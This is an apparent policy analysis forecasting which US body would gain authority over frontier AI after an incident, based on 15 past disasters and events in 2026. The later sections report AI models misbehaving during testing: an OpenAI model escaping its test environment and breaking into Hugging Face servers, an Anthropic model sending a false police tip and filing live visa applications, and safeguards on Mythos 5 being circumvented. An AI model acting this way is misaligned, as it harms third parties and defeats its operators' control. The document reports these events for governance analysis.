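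With one independent regulator in four disasters, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6 to 81 percent. If the true rate were 81 percent, the chance of seeing one or none in four disasters would be only 2.5 percent. If it were 0.6 percent, the chance of seeing at least one would also be 2.5 percent. Any rate between those two is reasonably compatible with the record, so four cases rule out only very low and very high rates.

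### Why famous disasters mislead

The interval is also valid only for a random sample, and these four disasters were not chosen at random. People remember a disaster partly because a new institution followed it. Suppose that 10 out of 100 disasters led to a new regulator, and that historians remember all 10 of those but only 10 of the other 90. Among the 20 remembered disasters, the rate would be 50 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent.

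Research on AI regulation has a similar problem. *Paths to an AI Agency* (Kelly, 2024) examined the origins of 13 agencies and found that a clear crisis often came first. Because every case ended with an agency, the study can't show how often a crisis ends without one. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) objected that researchers had mostly picked case studies by intuition. It searched the federal agencies systematically, scoring them on features such as the number of restrictions in their rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked first. This helps someone looking for a model to copy, but a search that starts from agencies also misses the disasters that produced none.

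*Policy Shock* (2017) starts from crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance and examines the responses to them. But Wiener and the book's other editors acknowledge that they studied cases in which some regulatory change typically followed, because they wanted to know how rules change after a crisis rather than whether they do. A forecaster cannot easily take a base rate from the wider literature either. Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) reviewed it and found its concepts persistently ambiguous.

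A better method is to list disasters first and then look up what happened after each one. The eleven below all drew wide attention in the United States, including three whose victims were mostly abroad. Because they are well known, adding them reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

### Eleven more disasters

**Grand Canyon, 1956.** Two airliners collided over the canyon on June 30, killing all 128 people aboard. A presidential adviser, Edward Curtis, proposed an independent aviation agency in May 1957, but Congress acted only after two more collisions in 1958, according to *Air Law*. The Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration, opened on December 31, 1958 (FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*). It took over responsibility for safety rules from the Civil Aeronautics Board, an independent commission. The new agency counts as an executive agency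 because it had a single administrator whom the president could dismiss.

**Thalidomide, 1962.** This sedative caused birth defects in thousands of children abroad, but a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve it for sale in the United States. In July, Senator Estes Kefauver alerted the press to revive a drug bill that was losing momentum, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The law that President Kennedy signed on October 10 required companies to prove that a drug worked and to get the FDA's approval before selling it (FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*). This case therefore counts as one in which an existing agency gained power.

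**Santa Barbara, 1969.** An oil well blew out off the California coast in January, and a senator introduced the National Environmental Policy Act three weeks later, according to the Nixon Foundation. People often link the spill to the creation of the EPA in December 1970, but the agency's own account of its origins, *The Guardian* (1992), does not mention the spill. The Interior Department kept control of drilling and tightened its rules, and a 1970 law gave federal agencies more power over spills. I count this as a case where disaster empowered an existing agency, but it is the least certain coding of the eleven.

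**Bhopal, 1984.** A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in India killed thousands of people, and the next year a leak at the company's plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 to the hospital. In 1986 Congress required companies to report the toxic chemicals they held and released (EPA's *What is EPCRA?*) and let the EPA fine those that did not.

A 1990 law also created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which opened in 1998. The CSB describes itself as independent but "non-regulatory". It investigates accidents but cannot give companies orders, so it is only a secondary outcome. President Trump had moved to eliminate it before a chemical tank failure in Washington State killed 11 people in May 2026 (Ludwig 2026, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*). In June the administration still wanted to close it (Maui News, *Trump administration wants to close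 the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*).

**Challenger, 1986.** After losing the space shuttle and its seven crew members, NASA set up a new safety office under its own administrator. No outside body gained power over NASA or its contractors. Investigators of the 2003 Columbia accident found that NASA's safety staff still depended on the programs they were supposed to check, so this case counts as no lasting change.

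**Exxon Valdez, 1989.** The Oil Pollution Act ended a long deadlock in Congress and gave the Coast Guard more power over tanker companies, which had to phase in double hulls and prepare plans for large spills. This case counts as an existing agency gaining power.

**Enron, 2001.** The energy company Enron went bankrupt after hiding its debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon after. Auditors had largely policed themselves. Five weeks after a larger fraud at WorldCom came to light in June 2002, President Bush signed a law creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline them. The Board counts as a new independent regulator because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could remove its members only for cause, a protection the Supreme Court weakened in 2010.

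After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress sharply criticized FEMA's response but strengthened the agency the following year. The new law widened FEMA's role in preparing for disasters and limited the homeland security secretary's power to take functions away from it. FEMA counts as an empowered existing agency, though it gained little power over companies.

**SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, 2020–21.** Russian spies used software from SolarWinds to break into federal agencies. Five months after the breach was discovered, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast. The TSA used existing powers to impose cybersecurity requirements on pipeline companies. In March 2022 Congress told CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to write rules requiring companies to report serious attacks, so this case counts as empowering an existing agency.

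President Biden also ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board five days after the pipeline shut down. The Board, made up of officials and private experts, could not compel anyone to testify and never reviewed the SolarWinds attack. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of telephone companies. The Board had been working for slightly less than three years, so it fails the test for lasting change.

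**737 MAX, 2018–19.** Two crashes of Boeing airliners killed 346 people. The FAA had approved the plane after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over company employees who do such checks. The FAA counts as an empowered existing agency.

**East Palestine, 2023.** A train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio in February. Within a month the state's two senators, JD Vance and Sherrod Brown, introduced a bipartisan rail safety bill. The full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. This case counts as no lasting change.

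### The combined rates

| Disaster | Main outcome | Body | Months until the change took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Canyon | New executive agency | FAA | 30 |
| Thalidomide | Empowered existing agency | FDA | 3 |
| Santa Barbara | Empowered existing agency | Interior Department | 14 |
| Three Mile Island | Empowered existing agency | NRC | 18 |
| Bhopal | Empowered existing agency | EPA | 22 |
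| Challenger | No lasting change | NASA | — |
| Exxon Valdez | Empowered existing agency | Coast Guard | 17 |
| September 11 | New executive agency | TSA | 5 |
| Enron | New independent regulator | Accounting oversight board | 17 |
| Katrina | Empowered existing agency | FEMA | 13 |
| 2008 crisis | New independent regulator | CFPB | 34 |
| Deepwater Horizon | Reorganized executive agency | BSEE | 17 |
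| 737 MAX | Empowered existing agency | FAA | 26 |
| SolarWinds and Colonial | Empowered existing agency | CISA | 15 |
| East Palestine | No lasting change | Federal Railroad Administration | — |

The count for thalidomide starts with the American news reports of July 1962. Cases with more than one event start with the first.

| Main outcome | Cases out of 15 | Raw rate | With one imaginary case added to each outcome | Exact 95% interval |
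|---|---|---|---|---|
| New independent regulator | 2 | 13% | 15% | 2–40% |
| New or reorganized executive agency | 3 | 20% | 20% | 4–48% |
| Empowered existing agency | 8 | 53% | 45% | 27–79% |
| Industry safety body | 0 | 0% | 5% | 0–22% |
| No lasting change | 2 | 13% | 15% | 2–40% |

Three of the original four disasters led to a new or reorganized body, but only two of the eleven others in the wider set did, which reverses the ranking of outcomes. Selection bias would produce a gap like this, though with so few cases, chance could also have contributed.

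Only the FDA and the TSA had their new authority within a year. The other 11 changes took 13 to 34 months. A forecast for 90 days or one year after a disaster should therefore strongly favor the arrangement that existed before it, even when a new law seems likely.

For comparison, Howell and Lewis classed 19 percent of the agencies that Congress created by statute as independent commissions. The share was 7 percent for agencies created by executive order, 3 percent for those created by secretarial order and 10 percent for those created by reorganization plan. Multiplying each share by the number of agencies created that way gives about 45 commissions among 425 new agencies, or 11 percent.

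Howell and Lewis's 11 percent is not directly comparable to the 13 percent in the table, because theirs is a share of new agencies and the table's is a share of all 15 disasters, most of which produced no new agency. Five of the disasters led to a new or reorganized body, and two of those bodies, or 40 percent, were independent regulators. Disasters may therefore produce independent regulators more often than ordinary politics does, but the interval for two cases in five runs from 5 to 85 percent. The 11 percent may also be too high for this purpose, because about eight of the 45 commissions came from executive or secretarial orders, which cannot protect anyone from dismissal by the president.

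### What separates the outcomes

The clearest difference among the cases is whether a federal regulator already covered the hazard.

| Before the disaster | Cases | New independent regulator | New or reorganized executive agency | Empowered existing agency | No lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A federal regulator covered the hazard | 9 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Much of the hazard had no federal regulator | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
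| The government ran the activity that failed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second row contains Bhopal, Enron, the 2008 crisis, and SolarWinds with Colonial Pipeline. Both independent regulators in this row filled a gap, one by overseeing auditors and the other by overseeing mortgage lenders that no federal agency had supervised. Frontier AI developers belong in this row too, since no federal body clearly has binding authority over them.

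The pattern could easily be luck. If two independent regulators were distributed at random among 15 cases, both would be in this group of four about 6 percent of the time. Even that figure overstates the strength of the pattern, because the cases were grouped after their outcomes were known. A forecaster could reasonably raise the estimate for a new independent regulator somewhat above 15 percent, but not to the 50 percent in that row.

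Blame does not reliably predict whether an agency will lose its authority. Critics faulted the existing agency after five disasters, but it lost authority after only two of them. The FAA lost airline security after 9/11, and the Interior Department broke up its drilling agency after Deepwater Horizon. The NRC gained powers after Three Mile Island, as did FEMA after Katrina and the FAA after the 737 MAX crashes. Congress seems to have considered whether anyone else could do the work, as it did when it kept the Federal Reserve in charge of the largest banks.

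An existing plan is a better guide to what a reform will contain than to how quickly it will pass. Kefauver's bill became law three months after the thalidomide story broke, while Warren's idea for a consumer agency took three years from publication to become law. Congress also changes plans to fit the disaster. Kefauver had started with drug prices and misleading advertising, and the FDA drafted the provisions meant to prevent another thalidomide.

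Balleisen lists repeated crises among the causes of significant change, because they add to the political pressure and give officials time to refine their ideas. A second event came before the main law in at least five of the 15 cases: the Grand Canyon collision, Bhopal, Enron, SolarWinds and the 737 MAX. But Congress passed no law after the East Palestine derailment, even though another of the railroad's trains derailed in Ohio a month later. Forecasters still have reason to keep a forecast open after a first incident that seems to change little.

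### How opponents shape a new agency

Base rates can suggest what kind of body will gain power, but they are little help in predicting how well it will work. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in a 1989 essay that American agencies are "not designed to be effective", because people who want them to fail help design them. Wikisum's *Moe*, a summary of the essay, sets out three competing aims.

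The groups that win a new agency worry that their opponents will one day run the government, so they write detailed rules into the law and shield the agency from politicians, even if this makes the agency clumsy. Opponents who can't stop the agency ask for ways to appeal, delay and interfere with its decisions. Presidents want an agency they can direct.

One of Moe's examples is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Warren later used as the model for a financial regulator. The CFPB fits Moe's theory well, since its protections and the limits on its power both came from bargaining between supporters and opponents. Moe also expected an agency's original design to survive later changes. The CFPB is a partial exception, because its main protections lasted no more than 15 years.

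The theory applies less well to reorganizations that an official can order. Interior Secretary Salazar divided the offshore drilling agency without needing any votes, so opponents had little chance to bargain over the design. If Congress creates the body, however, a forecaster should expect it to be weaker than its sponsors first proposed, and should read the opponents' amendments for clues about how it will be weakened.

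### How far the result depends on the coding

Several of the 15 codings are open to dispute. A forecaster could code the 2008 crisis by the Federal Reserve's gains instead of the CFPB's creation, and Enron by the SEC's gains instead of the accounting board's creation. Balleisen has asked whether Deepwater Horizon brought only limited or cosmetic change. If it did, that would favor coding it as an empowered existing agency. *Policy Shock* raises doubts about Katrina that would favor coding it as no lasting change.

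Two foreign disasters provide a rough check on the American base rate. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in the North Sea in 1988, Britain moved offshore safety from its energy department to an existing regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan created a new independent commission to replace its nuclear regulator, which had been housed in the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Neither case belongs in the base rate itself, because a parliamentary government with a majority can usually get a law passed more easily than a president can.

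| Coding choice | New independent regulator | New or reorganized executive agency | Empowered existing agency | No lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main coding | 13% | 20% | 53% | 13% |
| The Fed and the SEC replace the two new regulators | 0% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| The EPA is the outcome of Santa Barbara | 13% | 27% | 47% | 13% |
| Deepwater Horizon empowered an existing agency | 13% | 13% | 60% | 13% |
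| Katrina led to no lasting change | 13% | 20% | 47% | 20% |
| Challenger and Katrina are left out | 15% | 23% | 54% | 8% |
| Piper Alpha and Fukushima are added | 18% | 18% | 53% | 12% |

An empowered existing agency is the most common outcome in every row. The rate for a new independent regulator varies much more, from zero to 18 percent, because it depends on two American cases that someone could fairly code differently.

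The share of disasters that change nothing is probably too low in every row, because such disasters are the easiest to forget. If a researcher found five more of them, that share would rise from 13 to 35 percent. The share for existing agencies would fall to 40 percent, and the share for new independent regulators would fall to 10 percent.

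## How a frontier AI incident would differ from past disasters

After eight of the 15 disasters, an existing agency gained power. A forecaster who starts from that rate has to adjust it, because a frontier AI incident would differ from a reactor accident or a banking panic. Most of the differences are easy to document, but it is harder to judge how they would affect who gains power, since no past disaster combined them all and some have opposing effects.

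### No regulator to blame or strengthen

After Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon, officials could strengthen or break up an existing agency. Frontier AI has no licensing body, so officials would be somewhat less likely to empower an existing agency and more likely to create a new body. The evidence for this is thin. Of the four disasters in which much of the hazard had no federal regulator, two led to new independent regulators and two to stronger existing agencies. Since *Trump v. Slaughter* has probably ended removal protection for new regulators, most of the added probability of a new body should go to an executive agency.

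The offshore drilling agency and the TSA could tighten their rules soon after the Deepwater Horizon blowout and the pipeline attack because they already had the legal power to do so. No agency clearly has that power over AI developers, so most likely no federal body would control frontier AI 90 days after an incident. This prediction has stronger support than those based on a handful of past cases because it rests on current law.

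Existing agencies have begun to take on AI incident reporting and response without waiting for a disaster. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, in charge of designing the reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The task force's demand is not a law, but Congress has less reason to create a new agency each time an existing one takes on part of the work.

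### A technology the government wants for itself

The government had a stake in nuclear power and offshore oil, but it also wants to use frontier AI for defense and intelligence. Michael's assignment and the NSA's part in the October guidance show how early the security agencies became involved.

The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission, which combined military, promotional and safety work that Congress took 20 years to separate. A government that badly wants a technology may therefore accept a regulator with conflicting duties, which makes an independent regulator less likely and an executive agency, perhaps a security agency, more likely. This is only one precedent, and it is imperfect because the state controlled nuclear technology in its early years, while private companies lead in AI.

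Military value also makes a secret grant of power more likely, like the one the NSA received in 2001.

### Few developers, with most of the expertise

Unlike an oil spill, which anyone can see, a frontier AI incident may be detectable only by the model's developer. Hoefer describes a model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 while Anthropic was testing it. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Another model Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the site failed to load. Anthropic itself reported that episode to the government.

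Outside experts depend on the same companies for evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had unusually good access and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers.

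This dependence favors an agency that already works with the developers over a new one that would have to win their cooperation and hire people who understand the models. The Federal Reserve kept supervision of the largest banks in 2010 partly because it already knew them. There is good evidence that expertise is concentrated, but only moderate evidence that Congress would respond as it did then.

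Because there are only a few frontier AI developers, they could organize an industry safety body more easily than a larger industry could. But the nuclear industry's inspectors rely on plants sharing their mistakes. AI developers compete directly, and Anthropic's redactions suggest they might be reluctant to share theirs.

Developers also differ from most earlier industries in asking for regulation. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls this "not normal" and proposes a bipartisan commission to work out the government's role. Industry support should make a statute easier to pass, since in Moe's theory, opponents usually weaken a new agency. But in September ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) said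 the president still opposed regulation. Industry resistance was evidently not the only obstacle to a law, so the developers' support is a weak reason to expect one unless an incident also changes minds in Washington.

### Rivalry with China

Opponents of strict rules can argue that holding back American developers would let China overtake them. This argument makes a licensing system less likely, and voluntary arrangements or no lasting change more likely.

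The Washington think tank CNAS uses the same rivalry to argue for more attention to safety. Its *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025) warns that one large disaster could turn the public against AI and leave the United States behind its rivals. It cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. The association alone does not show how much of the decline the accident caused, since other factors, such as rising construction costs, could also have contributed.

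After Three Mile Island, President Carter's concern about imported oil, an older version of the argument about rivalry with China, did not stop Congress from raising the fines the NRC could impose. Rivalry with China may therefore do more to limit what an AI regulator can forbid than to stop the government from choosing a regulator. The evidence is weak, because needing a fuel is different from racing another country to build a technology.

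### Harm that is diffuse, disputed or repeated

Some serious harm may never count as a major incident in the forecast, because nobody can trace it to a frontier model. If a terrorist used a model to help design a pathogen, the outbreak might look natural. The origin of an outbreak can be hard to establish, and scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. The best evidence that a model was involved might be in the developer's records, if it kept them.

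People may also agree that a model was involved but disagree about what went wrong. The October guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or its information. One event can be both, but if an attacker directed the model's actions, the guidance does not treat those actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

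That distinction could affect which body gains power. If hackers tricked a model into attacking a hospital, Congress could treat the event as a cyberattack and strengthen CISA, as it did after SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline. If the model acted without instructions, there would be a stronger case for giving power to a body devoted to AI instead of a cybersecurity agency. This second prediction is only an inference, without a similar precedent.

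Repeated incidents could either increase the pressure for reform or get people used to the problem. A second event came before the main law in at least five of the 15 disasters. But the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that before the Challenger explosion, NASA's organization and culture had produced a "normalization of deviance" that obscured safety concerns. Legislators could likewise come to treat small AI incidents as routine. If harm is diffuse or disputed, the probability of no lasting change is higher than the 13 percent base rate, but repeated harm could raise or lower that probability.

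### How far AI could advance while Congress acts

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human expert needs for a task that the model is expected to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

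Dividing a delay by 3.6 months gives the number of doublings, and raising 2 to that number gives the growth in task length.

| Time after the event | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law creating the TSA | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| Homeland Security Act | 14 | 3.9 | 15 times |
| Dodd-Frank Act | 22 | 6.1 | 69 times |
| Three-year forecast date | 36 | 10 | 1,024 times |

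Suppose the best model at the time of an incident had a time horizon of one eight-hour day. If Congress took as long to respond as it did with the Homeland Security Act, the best model would have a horizon of about three working weeks by the time the law passed. If Congress took as long as it did with Dodd-Frank, the horizon would be about 14 working weeks.

The doubling time held up fairly well when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. It never changed by more than 10 percent. A 10 percent change would put the Dodd-Frank delay at between 5.6 and 6.8 doublings. The time horizons themselves were less certain. The doubling time could also be wrong if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

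However, doubling AI's time horizon does not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

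METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are mainly software tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models still did better than those of a year earlier, at a level METR calls "borderline above the bar".

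Data from inside the companies show rapid progress, but agents still fail to complete most multi-hour research tasks on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and for four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The October rate on the longer tasks was higher than the March rate on tasks half as long, so the length of task agents could do at a given success rate had at least roughly doubled in seven months. METR's trend implies nearly a fourfold increase over the same period.

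Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that task lengths estimated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those agents can handle inside OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate, and that the gap is widening. The comparison relies on converting scores from a different capability index into time horizons, which may account for some of the gap.

The calculation shows that a law written in response to one generation of models could take effect when much more capable ones are in use. Task length does not measure harm, so a 15- or 69-fold increase in it does not imply an equal increase in danger. Congress would not necessarily be as slow as before, since it created the TSA within 69 days after 9/11. The three-year figure assumes that the trend continues, and nobody knows whether it will last that long.

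Fast progress in AI favors bodies that can act immediately, either existing agencies or new offices the president can create by order. It may also raise the chance of a second incident before Congress has finished responding to the first. The evidence that AI changes faster than legislation is strong, but the effect of that speed on the choice of regulator is a guess.

### Do nuclear analogies mislead?

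Some scholars think that AI differs too much from older technologies for comparisons to be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Inspectors can monitor uranium more easily than software. AI also develops faster, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced international agreement about AI's risks.

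Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the technologies differ, and identifies three uses:

- It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe what is different about AI.
- It offers warnings. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, so a plan that locks in one country's lead in AI might fail for the same reason.
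- It makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ideas seriously.

This is a good defense of reading nuclear history, since even a very different case can provide a warning. But it does not justify calculating a base rate, which requires similar cases. Hatz also repeats other researchers' caution that a single historical episode is a sample of one.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, defend closer comparisons with past disasters. They argue that AI systems are "not so novel" and that disasters such as Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Challenger had organizational causes that also exist in technology companies, including constant rushing, weak internal controls and a reluctance to hear bad news. They also argue that in most of these disasters, people knew about the hazards but did not act on them. If an AI disaster had similar causes,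 investigators would probably reach familiar conclusions. But the article does not address who gains authority after a disaster.

The objections to nuclear analogies matter less for the wider record, because only one of the 15 disasters was nuclear. Many of the objections also concern plans for an international agency, which would face problems that a domestic regulator would not. A forecaster could reasonably give extra weight to SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, which involved software, private companies and hidden attackers, and to the 2008 crisis, which involved complex products that officials understood poorly. But these cases do not favor a single answer, because an existing agency gained power after the two cyberattacks and a new regulator gained power after the 2008 crisis.

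### The argument that no warning will be enough

Some people who expect AI to become far more capable than humans doubt that any disaster would bring an adequate response. A detailed version of this case appears in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that calls for a halt to frontier development. The supplement argues that people would not survive an attack by a hostile superintelligence, so any disaster they did survive would come from a weaker system. Officials might then fix that system and leave the larger danger alone.

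The supplement gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. Developers could say that the disaster proves the need for better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say that a smarter model would have noticed. The supplement also notes that COVID-19 did not lead to a global ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory leak was a possible cause. The United States responded forcefully to the September 11 attacks, but part of its response was to invade Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. The supplement concedes that politicians could use a small AI disaster to win a ban on superintelligence if they had prepared in advance.

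COVID-19 is a reason to raise the probability of no lasting change, especially when the cause is uncertain. The August 2025 claim that people have met AI's warning signs with a "collective shrug" is now too strong. In October 2026 the White House, which also had to deal with other incidents that year, responded to Anthropic's disclosures within days, although its guidance was voluntary.

If Congress gave an agency binding power over frontier models, that would settle the forecast of which body would control them, but supporters of a halt could still reasonably call the law inadequate. CNAS worries instead that a disaster would provoke too strong a reaction. Three Mile Island turned the public against nuclear power but left the NRC in charge. An AI disaster could likewise hurt the industry badly without much change in who regulates it.

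## What Washington did after the July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Forecasters can already test these ideas on one small, real case. In July 2026 an OpenAI model left its test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the breach, and a week later, on July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

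The forecast measures time from July 21, 2026, because the public learned that day that a frontier model was responsible. The 90-day date was October 19, 2026, and the later dates are July 21, 2027, and July 21, 2029.

The incident barely qualifies as major. It was sudden, and OpenAI publicly traced it to its models. But Jen Easterly, who led the cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, wrote in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) that no consequential harm followed. It is also fair to doubt that the incident came close to causing any. Congress would face more pressure after a deadly disaster, so its response in 2026 is weak evidence of how it would respond to one.

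### The first 90 days

| Date in 2026 | Days after July 21 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | 2 | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| August 3 | 13 | A House subcommittee's leaders and 15 state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| September 16 | 57 | Ten House members from both parties press their leaders to pass AI legislation |
| September 29 | 70 | The White House announces an executive order and an industry accord |
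| October 19 | 90 | No federal body has gained binding authority because of the incident |

Congress created the TSA 69 days after 9/11, but in the 69 days after OpenAI's announcement it passed no law giving anyone authority over frontier AI. The result at 90 days fits the wider record, in which only two of 15 disasters led to new authority within a year. This is weak evidence that the method works, because most forecasters would have expected the same result without it.

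In their August letters, leaders of the House Homeland Security cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing, and the attorneys general, all Republicans, told the company to preserve its records. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* calls this attention surprising, because Washington had largely ignored earlier incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to automate most of the work in several operations. Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Another attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. That attack drew even less notice in the United States.

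Digital Spirits suggests that the July incident drew wide attention partly because the AI companies presented it as important. If so, a company's publicity can affect whether an event opens a policy window, so forecasters cannot predict this from the harm alone.

Other events added to the pressure. Anthropic searched its own records and found three similar break-ins, and Meta disclosed another case on August 6. In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. The House members who wrote to their leaders that month were responding to both the break-in and the warnings, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. They called the recent incidents "warning shots" and noted that House committees had already approved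 dozens of bipartisan AI bills.

House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the November election, and said Congress should not "smother American innovation". President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### What the White House did in 2026

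The administration had settled on a voluntary approach before the incident and kept to it afterward. Earlier drafts of the June 2 executive order would have asked developers for access to certain models 90 days before release. The final version cut this to 30, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Days later, Trump signed a national security memorandum to speed up the security agencies' use of AI. The September order and accord and the October incident-reporting guidance gave no agency the power to punish a developer for refusing to cooperate.

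The Commerce Department came closer to binding authority on June 12, more than a month before OpenAI's announcement, when it used export law against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes a letter requiring Anthropic to get export licenses for the models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The sponsors of the kill switch bill say that the department in effect shut the models down, and that export law was an awkward way to do it.

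This episode complicates the claim that no federal body holds authority over frontier AI. Export law carries penalties, and a company with customers or staff abroad may have to withdraw a model everywhere if the model cannot be exported. But the law concerns what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, and it does not clearly let officials stop a company from training a dangerous model or releasing it only to Americans. Export licensing is therefore best counted as partial authority, and as a reason to take the Commerce Department seriously as a candidate to control frontier AI.

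In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models. They argued that its approach was creating uncertainty for companies and national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026).

Easterly proposed an AI risks council that would meet every week. She compared the summer's incidents to the warnings that officials received before 9/11 but did not put together. Technical leaders from the AI companies would join top intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities. They would write a classified assessment of the most dangerous plausible explanation. It would go to one senior White House official, who would have authority to order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the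 gravest risks to the president.

Easterly's council would need no new agency or statute, so a president could set it up quickly, but it would have the same weak legal footing as Tom Ridge's White House office after 9/11. Easterly wanted to correct the failure to spot danger early. The council could do that, but it could not make an unwilling company stop training a model.

### Proposals from before the incident

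Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025, ten months before the break-in. The bill would create a program in the Energy Department to assess advanced AI systems, and developers would have to take part before releasing such a system. A year later the two senators pressed for a vote, arguing that recent attacks by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

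A bill to write CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, into law had advanced further by the time of the incident. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25. The committee put off deciding whether to raise the center's funding above the bill's $20 million a year. Its chairman wanted more, and the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. In February, senators from both parties had reintroduced a separate bill to authorize the center, according to *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (2026), from Senator Hickenlooper's office. A statute would make CAISI harder to close, but the center would still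 test models rather than license them.

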